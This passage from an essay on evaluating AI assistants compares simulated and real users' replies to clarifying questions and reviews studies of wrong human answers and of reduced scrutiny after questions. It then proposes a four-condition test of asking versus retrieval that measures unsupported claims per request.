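
Differences between simulated and real users could bias a test of clarifying questions. Asking looks unnecessary if simulated users supply every detail at the start, and more effective than it is if they always reply promptly and correctly.

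An assistant's lower score with a simulated user doesn't prove that the simulator is more realistic. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, cites evidence that assistants do substantially worse with simulators trained on real users' messages. Zhou and colleagues included one such simulator, UserLM-8B, and the assistant succeeded less often with it than with people. But UserLM-8B resembled people less than GPT-4o did, scoring 62 against 71 on an index where groups of people, compared with each other, scored 93. The researchers attribute the assistant's low success rate to UserLM-8B's difficulty in playing its assigned role.

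Simulators are particularly poor at imitating users who leave. Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, took 2,790 real conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service and had a simulator write the customer's next message at selected points. Customers who did not buy showed resistance in 25.1% of their real messages, but in only 13.5% of the simulated ones. Telling the simulator it could lose interest made it more realistic on average, but too reluctant when playing customers who had bought.

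The share of people who resist a sales pitch is a poor guide to how many would abandon a request for help. A tester would do better to set the share of users who leave and try several values than to rely on a simulator for it.

*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* compares how real and simulated users respond when an assistant challenges something they have said. Among real users who replied, 5.7% said that the assistant had misread their request, compared with 21.2% for a GPT-based simulator. In a sample of 40 of these simulated messages, 19 reinterpreted the request, often by inventing something the user hadn't mentioned. A test of third-position repair with this simulator would therefore contain too many repairs, and some would contradict what the user originally meant.

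That simulator also pushed back 27.1% of the time whether the assistant had challenged or endorsed the user's view. Real users pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. Claude Sonnet 5.5 came closer to reproducing this difference but pushed back after half the challenges, so testers have to check each simulator separately.

The programming benchmark in *Don't Guess, Just Ask* (2026) gives its user simulator a human-validated requirements document and a persona based on real conversations. Two people then judged whether the simulator's behaviour matched the persona, without knowing which persona was in use. This tests whether the simulator follows its persona, but not whether real users would reply the same way. *Sim4IA-Bench* (2025) lists more direct checks, such as comparing success rates and showing judges human and simulated conversations side by side.

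### What real people do when a system asks

People's replies contain mistakes that most simulations leave out. In *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems* (Zou, Kanoulas and Liu, 2020), participants read a product description and then answered questions so that a search system could find the product. The questions took the form "Is [feature] relevant to the product you are looking for?", and participants could answer "yes", "no" or "not sure". The system used the actual answers of 48 participants, but for another 53 it secretly used the correct answer whatever they said.

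| | System used the correct answers | System used people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Replies: correct / not sure / wrong | 73% / 10% / 17% | 78% / 10% / 12% |
| Median questions answered per product | 7 | 14 |
| Stopped because they found the product | 77% | 38% |
| Stopped because they were tired | 14% | 34% |
| Found the system helpful | 84% | 66% |

About one reply in six was wrong, even though participants had just read the description and 98% of those in the first group called the questions easy. Wrong replies took about as long as correct ones, so response time wouldn't reveal them. Most of the errors came from a few questions, which suggests that better wording would help. When the system relied on people's own answers, it needed more questions, and more participants gave up.

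The median reply took about five seconds. Zou and colleagues paid the participants and assigned the products, and the questions were cruder than those a current model would write. Real shoppers might know better what they want but have less patience.

If 12% to 17% of the 240 replies in the earlier example were wrong, about 29 to 41 of System B's conversations would continue from a false detail. An answer based on such a reply may be wrong even though the user's words support it, so counting wrong answers would give a different result from counting unsupported claims.

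Clarifying questions can also change how carefully people read the answer. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions such as choosing an apartment or planning a trip. Half first answered two clarifying questions. Each participant saw three recommendations, two of which broke a requirement stated in the instructions. For example, a smart lock had to be installed within a week. The assistant might ask whether the participant wanted to install it personally, then make a recommendation that followed that preference but missed the deadline.

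Participants who answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. They also spent less time reviewing the recommendations and accepted more of them unchanged, including faulty ones. They were more likely to accept an error in a part of the decision that a question had covered than in other parts. Their general trust in the assistant didn't change.

The recommendations in the question group also matched people's stated preferences, so the study can't separate the effect of being asked a question from the effect of getting a more personal answer, though a real assistant would normally combine the two. In a pilot with 21 people, six noticed a broken requirement and only one noticed a factual error, although the sources were available. Users are therefore unlikely to catch unsupported facts, even without a question that makes them less careful.

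System B's advantage could shrink if users notice fewer errors after it asks a question. Suppose users notice 40% of errors when the assistant hasn't asked anything. They would miss 228 of A's 380 errors and 126 of the 210 that B makes without asking. If they also noticed 40% of the 72 errors B makes after asking, they would miss 169 of B's errors in total. If they noticed none of those 72, they would miss 198, and B's advantage in unnoticed errors would fall from 59 to 30.

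### A controlled comparison of asking and retrieval

The proposed design below combines methods from these studies. To find out what each remedy contributes, a tester could give the same model the same requests under four conditions: neither remedy, clarifying questions only, retrieval only, and both.

The tester first needs to know what is true and what the model can see. *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) provides both by using small artificial worlds, including grids of rooms and chess positions. Software holds the complete state of each world, controls which part the model sees and labels false claims automatically. Testers can then measure each type of error separately. In the grid worlds, GPT-5.5 made errors on 0.4% of questions about what it could currently see and 25.3% of questions about cause and effect.

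The travel assistant's world could consist of invented hotels, trains and bookings, so that no model could have learned the terms in training. Liu and colleagues count only false claims, but a tester who knows exactly what the model has seen can also identify true claims that nothing supported, such as a correctly guessed deadline.

The requests should vary in what is missing:

| What the model lacks | Example | What should help |
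|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The user names the booking, and the terms are already in the prompt | Answering at once |
| A detail | The prompt has the terms for both bookings, but the user doesn't say which she means | Asking |
| A fact | The user names the booking, but its terms are only in the company's files | Retrieval |
| Both | The user doesn't name the booking, and the terms are only in the files | Asking and retrieval together |

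Requests that already include all the necessary information show how often a system asks or searches needlessly. In every condition, the instructions should state the penalty for a wrong answer and allow the model to abstain. Otherwise one condition might look safer only because its instructions made abstaining easier.

Asking a question also gives the model a second attempt, which can help even without new information. A condition in which the user only writes "Please go on" would measure that effect. Another condition could use the same generic question every time, as the program in the masking test did when it repeated the original question.

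The tester can give a simulated user the missing details and set how often it gives correct, uncertain and wrong replies, and how often it leaves the conversation. The tester would run the comparison with several sets of rates, starting with those that Zou and colleagues observed. Zhou and colleagues recommend that real people then complete a smaller set of tasks, with easy and hard ones from each subject, to see whether the main conclusions hold.

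The main measure would be the number of unsupported claims per request in the answer the user has at the end. A checker that doesn't know the condition would compare each claim with the prompt, the retrieved text and the user's words, much as HalluHard's checker compares claims with web pages, and people would verify a sample. Several details of the count affect the result:

- Requests from users who leave stay in the total, recorded as unanswered. Dropping them would favour a system that drives away people with difficult requests.
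- The count is per request, because a system could lower its rate per claim by adding easy, well-supported statements.
- Clarifying questions have their own label from the start, which avoids the late relabelling that Sadi and colleagues needed.
- The checker also examines the questions, since an option that doesn't exist is itself an unsupported claim.
- Claims that the assistant withdrew during the conversation go in a separate count, because the user may already have acted on them.

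The tester would also report the number of right, wrong and missing answers, how many clarifying questions the model asked, how much time the user spent and, in the trials with people, how many errors the participants noticed.

Testing all four conditions shows whether the remedies reinforce each other. Suppose there are 60 unsupported claims per 100 requests with neither remedy, 50 with asking alone, 30 with retrieval alone and 12 with both. Asking removes 10 claims without retrieval but 18 with it, because knowing which booking the user means is more useful when the model can look up that booking's terms. The remedies can also interfere with each other, as search and questions did for GPT-5 in Deng and colleagues' test.

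The trial also has to be large enough. If A and B each handled a separate set of 1,000 requests, the 9.8-percentage-point difference in their wrong answers would have a 95% margin of error of about 4 points. With 100 each, the margin would be about 13 points and the difference could easily be chance, although giving both systems the same requests would usually narrow the margin. A small trial with people is therefore better suited to measuring how often they reply, leave and notice errors, and the tester can use those rates in the larger simulation.
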